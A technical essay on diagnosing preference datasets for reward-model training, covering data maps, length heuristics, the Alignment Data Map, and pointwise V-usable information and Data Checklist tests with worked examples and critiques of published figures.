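| Hard | −1.5, −1.7, −1.6, −1.8 | 0.18, 0.15, 0.17, 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 of 4 |
| Even | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 2 of 4 |

For the unstable pair, the four probabilities average 0.517. They differ from that average by −0.207, 0.129, −0.116 and 0.194. The mean of the squared differences is 0.028, and its square root is 0.17.

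The even pair has almost the same confidence and correctness as the unstable one, but the model's predicted probability for it stays near 0.5 throughout training. It belongs at the middle left of the map, outside the three regions that Swayamdipta and colleagues named. In a classification task, an example should eventually move away from that spot as a capable model learns its right answer, but a preference pair may not have a right answer. If half of all people prefer each response, a good reward model should predict 0.5. A model that can't tell a good response from a bad one would also predict 0.5, and the map gives both cases the same coordinates.

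#### Flipping a label

Flipping a pair's label while keeping the network's rewards fixed changes each probability p to 1 − p, and so changes the confidence μ to 1 − μ. Each difference from the mean changes sign but not size, since (1 − p) − (1 − μ) = −(p − μ), so the variability stays the same. The point therefore moves to its mirror image across the line where confidence is 0.5. The hard pair in the table would move from a confidence of 0.16 to 0.84 and keep its variability of 0.02.

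The mirror image is exact only while the rewards stay fixed. Retraining the network with the reversed label changes them, because every update on that pair pulls its margin towards the new label. This probably explains why some of the flipped WinoGrande examples became more variable.

Because of this symmetry, a hard preference pair is one that the network would find easy with the opposite label. The label may be wrong, or the network may have learned a heuristic such as "prefer the longer response" when the annotator rightly chose the shorter one. A network that relied on length alone would put pairs with a longer chosen response in the upper half of the map and all the others in the lower half, regardless of how carefully people had labelled them.

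The finding that difficult examples are good for training may also be reversed for preference data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* reports that language models learn preference pairs in much the same order across training runs, so a pair's difficulty depends little on the particular run. It also reports that overly difficult pairs significantly lowered performance across four language models and two datasets, and that a model's capacity determines how much difficulty it can handle. The results from RoBERTa-large and DistilRoBERTa are at least consistent with the claim about capacity.

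### When training lasts a single epoch

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained for five or six epochs, but developers often train reward models for only one because the models overfit easily. Singhal and colleagues, for example, usually stopped after one or two. After a single epoch, each pair has only one probability, so its standard deviation is zero.

One solution is to save several checkpoints within the epoch. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest measuring every few training steps as an alternative to every epoch, ignoring the earliest steps, before training has settled. They also found that variability from a run they stopped early correlated well with variability from a complete run. In a single epoch, the model trains on each pair only once, so every checkpoint needs a separate scoring pass over the dataset. Four checkpoints on 100,000 pairs mean 400,000 extra comparisons, although these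 take less compute than training steps.

Identical pairs could also receive different coordinates because of the order in which the network trains on them. If the four checkpoints are evenly spaced, the network has already trained on pairs from the first quarter of the data by the first checkpoint, but it doesn't reach pairs from the last quarter until after the third. Repeating the run with a different order and averaging the results would reduce the effect.

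Another solution is to train for longer than usual and use the longer run only for the map. Singhal and colleagues did this with five epochs, ignoring the first because its predictions were noisy and calculating their statistics from the other four. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall much even after the fifth epoch. A network that sees a pair several times may still memorise its label, making the pair look easier than it would have in ordinary training.

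A third approach replaces checkpoints with separate models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models, built as ten output layers on one partly trained network and trained on the same preference data. The variance of the ten rewards for each accepted response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. These figures probably overstate how much the models' predicted preferences differ. If one model assigns two responses rewards of 5 and 3 while another assigns them 1 and −1, the variance for the first response is 8, yet both models have a margin of 2 and predict the same probability. A data map should therefore use the spread of the predicted probability, σ(m), across the ensemble.

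Spread across the models in an ensemble shows whether a pair's ranking depends on accidents of training, while spread across checkpoints shows whether the ranking changed during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues regard checkpoints as a substitute for an ensemble, since they require less computation, though they lose some of the ensemble's diversity.

### Length on the maps of three preference datasets

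Singhal and colleagues drew data maps for the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD data to find out why their reward models depended so heavily on length. They averaged the margins without converting them to probabilities, so their "confidence" is the mean margin, and a value of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The choice between margins and probabilities matters most for variability. If a pair has margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at successive checkpoints, their standard deviation is 1.12, compared with 0.70 for the unstable pair in the table above. After conversion to probabilities, the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.17, so the unstable pair is now the more variable one. A map made from margins can therefore show high variability for a pair that the model ranked correctly at every checkpoint with growing certainty.

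In all three datasets, most pairs had a mean margin close to zero and little variance, meaning that the models barely distinguished the two responses and further training did not change that. WebGPT was the most extreme, with a map nearly symmetric about zero. Flipping a label turns a margin of m into −m, so labels with almost no relation to the model's ranking would produce a symmetric map. Consistent with this, the WebGPT reward model was only 61.5% accurate. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, the pairs with higher variance tended to have positive mean margins. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning some correct features there, which fits the example of a steadily rising margin.

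Singhal and colleagues suspected that the few pairs with large margins had a disproportionate effect on training. They sorted the pairs into bins by mean margin and calculated how often the chosen response in each bin was the longer one. That share rose almost in proportion to the mean margin. If a reward model's ranking were unrelated to length, the share would be about the same in every bin (55.7% for WebGPT). The chosen response was usually longer when the model scored it much higher than the rejected response, and usually shorter when the model scored it much lower.

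The models' strong predictions favoured the longer response whether they were right or wrong. The wrong predictions are stronger evidence that the models relied on length. In the easy pairs, people might have preferred the longer response for good reasons, such as a fuller explanation, and a reward model that recognised those reasons would produce the same pattern. Those reasons don't explain as well why nearly all the confident mistakes also favoured the longer response. WebGPT had the clearest relationship between margin and length, and also the smallest share of the later gain in reward that came from anything other than length.

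These "mistakes" are more simply explained by the models' reliance on length than by label errors. Some may still be label errors in which the longer answer was better, since nobody relabelled the pairs to check. But for label errors to explain the pattern, most of the clearest ones would have to favour short answers in all three datasets, even though each had a different source of labels and RLCD had no annotators. The pairs at the bottom of a preference data map are therefore a poor list of label errors, because they also include pairs that contradict the heuristic. Discarding them could make a model rely on the heuristic more.

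Singhal and colleagues also changed the data and drew new maps. They added artificial pairs to WebGPT in which the "chosen" response was one annotators had rejected for that prompt, and the "rejected" response was a good answer to a different prompt. The added pairs formed a separate group with large positive margins, presumably because an answer to the wrong question is easy to recognise. Removing the easiest pairs from RLCD made its map narrower and more centred on zero, much like WebGPT's. They also retrained reward models on low-confidence pairs alone, to test whether the easy pairs were interfering with learning from the rest.

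#### Why the map needs a named feature

A map's coordinates are computed only from rewards and labels, so they contain no information about what the responses say or how long they are. A dataset whose easy pairs have a longer chosen response could produce the same map as one whose easy pairs have a factually correct chosen response. Singhal and colleagues found the length heuristic because they already suspected it and plotted response length against mean margin. If the models had relied on exclamation marks instead, the same plot would have been flat and would not have indicated which feature to check next.

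Being easy doesn't count against a pair either. The artificial WebGPT pairs were the easiest of all, and what made them easy was whether a response answers the question, a feature that a reward model should certainly use.

A rising line for length is not conclusive either, because the line would also rise if the model rewarded something else that longer answers tend to have, such as more facts.

A person could also read through the easiest and hardest pairs and look for shared features. This might well reveal a feature as visible as length, but is less likely to reveal a slight preference for a certain tone or a pattern that appears in only a few hundred of 100,000 pairs.

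### The Alignment Data Map

A newer method has a similar name and a similar-looking plot but measures something else. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, which appeared in the Findings of the ACL in 2026, score each response to an instruction for quality. The vertical axis is the mean of those scores and the horizontal axis is their variance:

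mean = (s₁ + … + s_n) / n

variance = [ (s₁ − mean)² + … + (s_n − mean)² ] / n

The scores can come from a language model acting as a judge, an existing reward model, or a comparison with a reference answer. For their main experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer and used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each response was to it in meaning.

The map has no training dynamics because it is made without training a model on the pairs. It also needs no preference labels, so flipping one would not change either coordinate. With two responses, the variance is (s₁ − s₂)²/4, so ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by the size of the gap between their scores. Two responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have the same variance as two with scores of 0.4 and 0.2 (0.01), but the pairs' means are 0.8 and 0.3. Lee and colleagues added the vertical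 axis because a method that considers only the gap would treat these pairs alike.

High variance means nearly the opposite on the two kinds of map. On a map drawn from training dynamics, it marks examples on which the model's predictions changed during training, while on the Alignment Data Map it marks instructions for which some responses are clearly better than others, so the preference should be obvious.

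#### Selecting pairs for training

Lee and colleagues wanted to find the instructions most worth sending to annotators. They took 19,579 instructions from UltraFeedback with existing GPT-4 labels, put the third with the highest variance in one group, and split the rest into halves with high and low mean scores. They then trained language models on the preferences in each group using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called SimPO, neither of which needs a separate reward model. The table gives win rates against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

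| Training data | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95% | 3.95% | 4.30% | 4.30% |
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% | 6.82% | 4.77% |
| High variance | 8.59% | 4.23% | 6.86% | 5.03% |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.55% | 5.17% | 7.20% | 5.20% |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.73% | 25.24% | 6.65% | 5.79% |
| Everything | 18.19% | 17.54% | 6.81% | 5.32% |

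For Llama-3-8B, the group with low variance and a high mean was clearly the best third, and with SimPO it beat the full dataset by almost eight points. The advantage also appeared when the scores came from a reward model (27.59%) or from GPT-4's ratings (16.28%, slightly below the full dataset). For Mistral-7B, selecting this group made little difference on this test, and with DPO it was the worst third.

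The SimPO result for Llama is less solid than it looks. Training on most of the other thirds barely changed the model's score from its starting 3.95%. Even the third with the highest mean scores overall, chosen without regard to variance, reached only 4.82%, although it probably shares many instructions with the group that reached 25.24%. A gap that large suggests that SimPO training sometimes failed for reasons that may have little to do with data quality. Lee and colleagues report repeating the experiment with three random seeds. They describe these runs as SimPO, but the values match their DPO results. In these runs, the selected third averaged 16.8%, a random third 13.2% and the full dataset 18.0%, a believable but much smaller benefit.

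The second dataset, Preference-Dissection, contains 5,240 human-labelled pairs. All the groups and the full dataset scored between 4.2% and 5.0%, a range so narrow that the experiment provides little evidence about the method.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found the opposite about pairs with large gaps. It divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings. Training on the pairs with the largest gaps gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rates, and training on those with the smallest gave the lowest. Lee and colleagues' use of reference answers does not explain the conflict, because their high-variance group also did poorly when they used GPT-4's ratings as scores. The conflict also remains if one ignores the mean, since a random half of their low-variance instructions reached 13.73% with DPO, compared with 8.59% for the high-variance group.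 The experiments differ in other details of selection and training, so neither is enough to conclude that obvious preferences are generally good or bad for training.

#### Checking existing labels

The Alignment Data Map can flag doubtful labels only with an extra step. Lee and colleagues treat the annotators' ratings of the n responses as one list of numbers and the quality scores as another, and calculate the cosine similarity between them:

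agreement = (s₁y₁ + … + s_n y_n) / ( √(s₁² + … + s_n²) · √(y₁² + … + y_n²) )

where y is the annotated rating. A low value is supposed to indicate a wrong label. One example asks who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard* and wants only the name. The second of four responses gives just that, "LaVern Baker", and has a quality score of 1.0, while the others score 0.22, 0.08 and 0.11. GPT-4 had rated the four responses 3.25, 2.75, 3.0 and 2.5, so an answer that began with "Cher" came out on top.

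That rating is plainly wrong, but the formula is a crude way to find it. It gives 0.67 for these numbers, and would give only 0.73 if GPT-4 had swapped its ratings of the first two responses and put LaVern Baker first. If all four quality scores had been equal, the value would be above 0.99 however GPT-4 had ordered the responses. Uneven quality scores affect the measure more than a wrong ranking does, which may be why Lee and colleagues found many of the low values in the high-variance region. An ordinary correlation, which first subtracts the mean from each list, would rise from −0.17 to 0.75 after the swap.

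To test the method, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B twice on the 1% of UltraFeedback with the lowest agreement, once with the original labels and once with labels from the quality scores. They report that the quality scores consistently gave better results, but the win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, were mixed. With DPO, the win rate was higher with the quality scores, at 28.8% compared with 25.6% for the original labels. With SimPO, it was lower, at 28.1% compared with 30.9%. The untrained model had a win rate of 27.8%, so none of these differences is large, and 1% of the data may be too little to learn from.

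In the Preference-Dissection data, the response that people preferred had the higher quality score in about 68% of the pairs, not far below the 72.6% agreement among the labelers who worked on InstructGPT. Lee and colleagues then trained on only the pairs where the score and the human preference disagreed. Training on labels from the scores gave a win rate of 31.9% on MT-Bench, compared with 28.1% for human labels. They conclude that the scores are reliable even where they contradict human preferences. But GPT-4o wrote the reference answers that the scores are based on and also judged the test, so the models trained on those scores had learned to produce answers that their judge favored. The people who disagreed with GPT-4o may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted a different kind of answer.

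## Usable information and the difficulty of a single pair

Usable information measures, in bits, how much a model could learn from one part of the input, such as the lengths of the two responses. Neither kind of data map shows this. The unit is the same for a whole dataset, a single feature or a single pair, so one can compare them directly. The measure adapts mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, to observers with limited computational power.

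### Why Shannon's measure does not fit

The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it. A label that is equally likely to take either of two values has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing an input X lowers that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose someone encrypts every response in a preference dataset. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the responses, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the labels as the original text. But a reward model trained on the encrypted text would do no better than guessing. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attribute this mismatch to Shannon's definition of mutual information, which puts no limit on the observer's computation.

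The same assumption leads to the data processing inequality, a theorem that no function of X can have more mutual information with Y than X has. Decrypting a text or converting it into a language model's internal representation therefore adds no mutual information with the label, although both steps make labels much easier to predict.

### Limiting the observer

Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a *predictive family* V, a set of functions that each take an input and return a probability for every possible label. All the networks that fine-tuning could produce from one language model form such a family. Write f[x](y) for the probability that the function f gives to label y after seeing x, and f[∅](y) for the probability it gives after a null input, such as an empty string. The *V-entropy* and *conditional V-entropy* are the lowest average losses that the family can achieve without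 the input and with it:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) over all f in V

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all f in V

V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For one family of linear models, it equals the R² of linear regression up to a scale factor.

The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*. If some function in V can output a set of probabilities, V must contain a function that outputs those probabilities for every input. The observer can then ignore the input, so having it never makes the best achievable prediction worse, and V-information cannot be negative. Neural networks generally satisfy this condition because setting the weights on the input to zero makes their output constant.

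Processing the inputs can raise usable information, as an invented dataset shows. Half its prompts ask for a brief answer and half for a detailed one, and annotators always pick the response whose length suits the request. For each kind of request, the first response is longer 50% of the time. Let V be logistic regression whose two inputs are the kind of request and which response is longer. Neither input predicts the label alone, and logistic regression can only add their separate effects, so its best prediction is 50% for every pair and the V-information is 0 bits. If the two inputs are replaced with one, whether the first response has the requested length, the same family can predict every label and the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, and a small neural network could extract it from the original inputs.

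### Pointwise V-information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, split V-information into contributions from single examples, which they call *pointwise V-information* (PVI). Let g be the best function in V without the input, and g′ the best function with it. Then

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

PVI is positive when seeing the input raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and negative when it lowers that probability. V-information is the average PVI, so it can be positive even if many examples have negative values.

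Estimating PVI takes two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on the training examples. This gives g′.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels, with an empty string in place of every input. This gives g, which can learn only how common each label is.
3. For each held-out example, subtract the log-probability that g gives the recorded label from the one that g′ gives it.

The examples being scored have to be held out of training because a network can memorise the labels it trains on, which would inflate the scores. To score every pair in a dataset, one can divide the dataset into five parts and train five times, each time leaving out one part and scoring it. Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same part, since they often also share a response.

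### The formula for preference pairs

For a preference pair, the input is the prompt with both responses, and the label is whether the first or the second response is the chosen one. If the order is random, the null model can do no better than 50%. Its term is then 1 bit for every pair, and if p is the probability that g′ gives to the recorded label,

PVI = 1 + log₂ p.

| Probability of the recorded label | Margin | Loss | PVI | PVI with the label flipped |
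|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 1.609 | −1.32 | 0.68 |

A pair can score at most 1 bit, but there is no minimum, so confident mistakes weigh heavily in an average. The pairs in the top and bottom rows average −0.24 bits, even though the model ranked one of them correctly.

The loss column is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and PVI equals 1 − loss / 0.693. A developer who has a reward model's losses on held-out pairs can therefore calculate their PVIs directly. The null model is unnecessary because a reward model gives two empty responses equal rewards and so predicts 50%.

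Strictly, Bradley–Terry reward models do not satisfy optional ignorance. None of them can give the first response a 90% chance of being preferred in every pair, since swapping the two responses would turn 90% into 10%. This does not matter when the order is random, because the only constant prediction the observer needs is 50%, which a model can make by giving every response the same reward.

A model that reads both responses together needs a null model if the order isn't random. Suppose the chosen response comes first in 60% of pairs. If the model assigns the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the pair has 0.58 bits of usable information when the chosen response comes first and 1.17 bits when it comes second.

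Using T5-base, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues, in *Data Checklist*, estimated 0.117 bits of usable information in SHP and 0.0247 bits in UltraFeedback. A calibrated model that was equally sure of its choice in every pair would need a probability of 70% to reach the SHP figure, and 59% to reach the one for UltraFeedback. (These conversions assume that the label is a single token, because Zhang and colleagues average the log-probability over the label's tokens.)

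Such low values don't prove that the labels are bad. A larger model might extract more information, and disagreement between people also limits how much any model can extract. If 70% of people would prefer the same response in each pair, even a perfect reward model could extract only 0.119 bits from labels that record one person's choice.

### Information beyond a known feature

Someone who knows that length predicts the labels may want to know what the rest of the text adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define *conditional V-information* for this purpose. With B as the known feature,

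I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X).

One estimates it by training a model on B alone and another on B and X joined, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. Training the second model on X alone would not work, because X may lack something that B contains.

Suppose that in 10% of pairs exactly one response contains a factual error, and annotators always reject it. In the other 90% they pick the longer response 80% of the time. Length is no guide to which response has the error. For a family that can combine the two features freely, the usable information is as follows:

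| Input | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.222 bits |
| Factual errors | 0.100 bits |
| Both | 0.350 bits |

The conditional V-information of errors given length is 0.350 − 0.222, or 0.128 bits. This is more than errors provide alone, because a model whose input shows which pairs contain an error can also predict from length with more confidence in the others. Subtracting the value for length from the value for errors gives −0.122 bits, which wrongly implies that checking facts makes predictions worse.

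Ethayarajh and colleagues applied conditional V-information to a dataset of tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language. The text contained 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT-base, an early language model, and 50 potentially offensive words accounted for 0.490 of them. Given each tweet's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), those words still provided 0.482 bits, so little of their information came from sentiment. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity to test preference datasets for reliance on length.

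### What the scores showed on text classification

Most evidence about PVI comes from classification datasets and from models that are small by current standards. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BART-base extracted the most usable information, followed by BERT-base, DistilBERT and GPT2-small, and the models' accuracies were in the same order. BERT-base extracted more from SNLI than from MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, and least from CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical.

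The researchers retrained BERT-base on altered inputs to find where the information was. Depending on the label, the model extracted an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits from each intact SNLI example and 0.98 to 1.22 bits from each example with its words shuffled. It still extracted 0.55 to 0.59 bits from the second sentence alone, although judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both. The second sentences must therefore contain an annotation artefact, which a data map of the intact examples would not have revealed.

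#### Wrong labels

Some of the examples with the lowest PVI had wrong labels. In one, the first sentence describes a laughing woman, but the second, "The woman is not laughing", is labeled as following from it. Its PVI was −7.9 bits. If SNLI's three labels are equally common, the model gave the recorded label a probability of about 0.1%.

A correctly labelled example scored even lower, at −8.7 bits. Its label is that "Women are playing ping pong" follows from a sentence about women enjoying table tennis, and BERT-base apparently failed to connect the two names. Low PVI is a reason to reread an example, but it doesn't establish that the label is wrong. To support their claim about mislabelled examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues listed the ten lowest-scoring examples in SNLI and in CoLA and judged the labels themselves. This is much weaker evidence than the blind relabelling used for the data-map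 results.

They also report that predictions start to go wrong at around 0.5 bits in all three datasets, and present this as an advantage of a common scale. But the threshold depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. With three equally common labels, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0.58 bits. The threshold doesn't carry over to preference pairs, where a prediction becomes wrong exactly when PVI falls below 0.

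#### Stability

The PVIs of SNLI examples correlated above 0.80 between any two of the four models. Four runs of BERT-base with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. Training time mattered more. PVIs from the first and tenth epochs of one BERT-base run correlated at 0.76.

On CoLA, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to CoLA having less usable information, and expect the correlation to approach zero in a dataset that has none. T5-base also extracted little information from preference data, about a ninth of the available bit from SHP and a fortieth from UltraFeedback, whereas BERT-base extracted about three quarters of the maximum from SNLI. The high correlations on SNLI are therefore a poor guide to how stable PVI is on preference data.

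### PVI compared with data maps

Ethayarajh and colleagues used DistilBERT to draw a data map of SNLI's test set and coloured each point by its PVI. PVI closely tracked confidence, the map's vertical axis. Average PVI was highest for the easiest tenth of the examples, lower for the most ambiguous tenth, and lowest for the hardest tenth.

The match is unsurprising, because both scores depend on the probability of the recorded label. Confidence averages this probability over several checkpoints, while PVI takes its logarithm at one. The difference is easiest to see in the four invented pairs from the previous section, if one treats them as held-out pairs:

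| Pair | Confidence | Variability | PVI at third checkpoint | PVI at fourth checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Unstable | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| Hard | 0.16 | 0.02 | −1.57 | −1.82 |
| Even | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

At the fourth checkpoint, the unstable pair looks moderately easy, and its PVI does not show that the model ranked the two responses in the opposite order one checkpoint earlier. A data map records this change as variability.

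The logarithm also makes a difference between low probabilities look larger than the same difference between high ones. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers PVI by 0.17 bits, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 1 bit. PVI therefore spreads out the pairs that the model gets badly wrong, which helps when choosing a few hundred to reread. For other purposes, PVI's main advantage over a data map is that one can calculate it from an altered input and express the result in bits.

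### How far the value depends on the model and the data

A pair's PVI is defined only relative to a model family. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimated PVI without fine-tuning by giving a language model two prompts, one containing a few examples with their labels and the other containing only the labels. Scores from models with similar architectures and training data agreed much better than scores from dissimilar models.

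The choice of examples in the prompt also mattered. Scores from different sets of examples had a median correlation of 0.71, but in 23% of cases the correlation was below 0.3. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the estimates quite stable, partly because a statistical test found no significant difference in the average PVI between sets. That is weak evidence that individual scores are stable, because they can shift in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

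Difficulty scores can differ between training runs even within the same model family. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier 40 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and compared several measures of difficulty. These included average loss during training, which is closely related to PVI, but not PVI itself. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, divided the images at the median into an easy half and a hard half, and repeated this with five other runs. Depending on the score, between 5% and 20% of the images changed halves.

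The scores of hard images generally varied most from run to run. This makes the problem worse for anyone looking for label errors, who will mostly be checking the hardest examples. The correlations of nearly 0.9 between seeds on SNLI are compatible with this variation, since a list can keep its overall order while many individual examples move. A list of suspect pairs from a single run is therefore unreliable, though averaging PVI over several runs should help.

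The amount of data matters as well. V-information refers to the best function in the family, but training on a finite sample may not find it. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when one estimates V-information from N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is no larger than

4R + 2B · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N ),

where R grows with the complexity of the family and B is the largest size that a log-probability can have. For 100,000 preference pairs, predictions between 1% and 99%, and a δ of 0.05, the second term alone is 0.10 bits. That is nearly as large as the whole estimate for SHP. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful for preference data.

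A practical check is to train on growing fractions of the data and see whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the same estimate from 80% of the training set as from the full set. Where the estimate is still rising, they suggest using Bayesian mutual information, a measure from Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). It measures how much information an observer can extract after learning from a given number of examples, and under certain conditions it approaches V-information as that number grows. With very little data it can be negative. In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments on grammar, an observer with few examples predicted worse from BERT's representations than from label frequencies alone.

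## Testing a preference dataset for a heuristic named in advance

To test whether length predicts the labels in a dataset, one can fine-tune a model on the lengths alone and measure how many bits of usable information it extracts. *Data Checklist*, by Zhang and colleagues, builds ten pass-or-fail tests from measurements like this one. They are modeled on unit tests in software engineering, which automatically check that one part of a program behaves as expected. Each test requires some amount of usable information to be above or below a tolerance ε, and a *data checklist* is a collection of these tests for one dataset. The tolerance, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.01 bits, allows for estimates that come out slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

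### Ten tests in five pairs

X is the full input (the prompt and both responses), and Y is the label. The user picks a feature Φ and builds its complement Φ′, a version of the input that keeps everything except the feature. For length, Φ is the difference between the two responses' word counts. To make Φ′, Zhang and colleagues repeat the shorter response until it is as long as the longer one.

| Quantity | Passes above ε | Passes below ε | Meaning for length if above ε |
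|---|---|---|---|
| I_V(X → Y) | Viability | Unviability | The full text helps to predict the label |
| I_V(Φ → Y) | Applicability | Inapplicability | The length difference helps on its own |
| I_V(Φ′ → Y) | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity | The text still helps once the lengths are equal |
| I_V(X → Y), given Φ | Insufficiency | Sufficiency | The text adds something to the length difference |
| I_V(X → Y), given Φ′ | Necessity | Redundancy | The original text adds something to the equalised text |

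The last two rows of the table are conditional V-information. The five pairs require six models in total, each fine-tuned on a different input: no input, X, Φ, Φ′, Φ together with X, and Φ′ together with X. Each quantity in the table is the difference between the average losses of two of these models.

Zhang and colleagues describe Φ as the chosen response's word count minus the rejected one's, but they can't have given the model exactly that. A positive number would mean the longer response was chosen, so a model that also saw the two responses could tell which was chosen. The fourth quantity would then be close to 1 bit, many times what they report. Presumably they subtracted the second response's word count from the first's.

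The developer decides which outcome in each pair is desirable, so passing a test can be bad news. In most cases, a developer would want length to be inapplicable. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, one would want offensive words to be applicable, because slurs are evidence of hate speech, but insufficient, because hate speech doesn't always contain them. Using DistilGPT2, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues estimated 0.649 bits in the tweets and 0.563 bits in the offensive words alone. The user chooses the threshold ε, and the insufficiency test passes at 0.01 but fails at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues consider the larger value reasonable for someone who wants no single feature to dominate.

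They also state that exclusivity implies sufficiency, and that necessity is a stronger condition than applicability. Neither claim holds in general, and the invented dataset from the previous section is a counterexample to both. Its annotators always pick the response whose length suits the request. Let V be a family of neural networks that can learn this rule. The length difference alone gives 0 bits because the longer response wins half the time, so applicability fails. The equalised text also gives 0 bits, provided it has no trace of which response was longer, so exclusivity passes. The full text adds 1 bit to either the length difference or the equalised text, so sufficiency fails and necessity passes. A developer who ran only the applicability test would conclude that length had no effect on these labels, although every label depends on it.

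### Length in SHP and HH

Zhang and colleagues ran the length tests with T5-base on SHP, the Reddit dataset, and ran two of them on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH. All values are in bits.

| What the model reads | SHP | HH-helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 | – |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Full text, beyond the length difference | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Equalised text alone | 0.031 | – |
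| Full text, beyond the equalised text | 0.073 | – |

Every value exceeds ε. By the checklist, length in SHP is applicable and necessary but neither sufficient nor exclusive. In HH-helpful, it is applicable but not sufficient. A model given only the difference in word count between two Reddit comments could extract more than half as many bits as one given their full text.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the scores of single SHP pairs. When length alone predicted the label correctly, the pair's PVI from length was fairly high, and the text added roughly nothing. Such pairs were more common when the two responses differed greatly in length.

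They conclude from the two datasets that the length artefact is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data. The estimates point that way, but with only one dataset of each kind, the comparison can't separate the effect of the label source from the effects of other differences between the datasets. For example, Redditors wrote the SHP responses, while language models wrote the ones in HH.

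The 0.031 bits from the equalised text are the hardest to interpret. A response repeated three times was the shorter one, so a model that detects the repetition can recover the length information that the padding was supposed to remove. The padding could also lower the estimate, because repeated text does not resemble the original data and may make a good short answer look bad. The value is therefore only a rough measure of the information SHP would provide without length.

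### Do the published numbers add up?

The losses behind these values have to fit together, which gives a way of checking them. The loss of the model that reads only length appears in two of the quantities with opposite signs, so it cancels when one adds them:

I_V(Φ → Y) + I_V(X → Y | Φ) = [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Φ)] + [H_V(Y|Φ) − H_V(Y|Φ, X)] = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Φ, X)

The sum is the usable information in the text and the length difference together. For SHP it is 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 bits, which is more than the 0.117 bits in the text alone, even though the text already determines the length difference. This would be impossible with Shannon's mutual information, but it can happen with usable information because T5-base may be bad at counting words and doesn't need to count them when the difference is stated. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point about altered inputs in general and warn against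 treating the full text's value as an upper limit.

The same sum for the equalised text is 0.031 + 0.073 = 0.104 bits. This should be the usable information in the original and equalised texts together, but it is 0.013 bits less than the 0.117 bits in the original alone. The true value cannot be lower than 0.117 bits, because a model can ignore extra text. Rounding in the published table could account for at most 0.0015 bits of the shortfall, so the combined error is larger than ε.

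Of the six models, the one that read both versions ended up with a higher loss than the one that read only the original. Joining the two versions makes the input more than twice as long, so some text may have been lost beyond the model's input limit. The model may also have overfit, which reduces usable information before it reduces accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, estimates of usable information were at their lowest by the end while accuracy had barely declined, because the models had become less certain of labels they still predicted correctly. Finally, the training set may have been too small for the model to learn to ignore the extra text.

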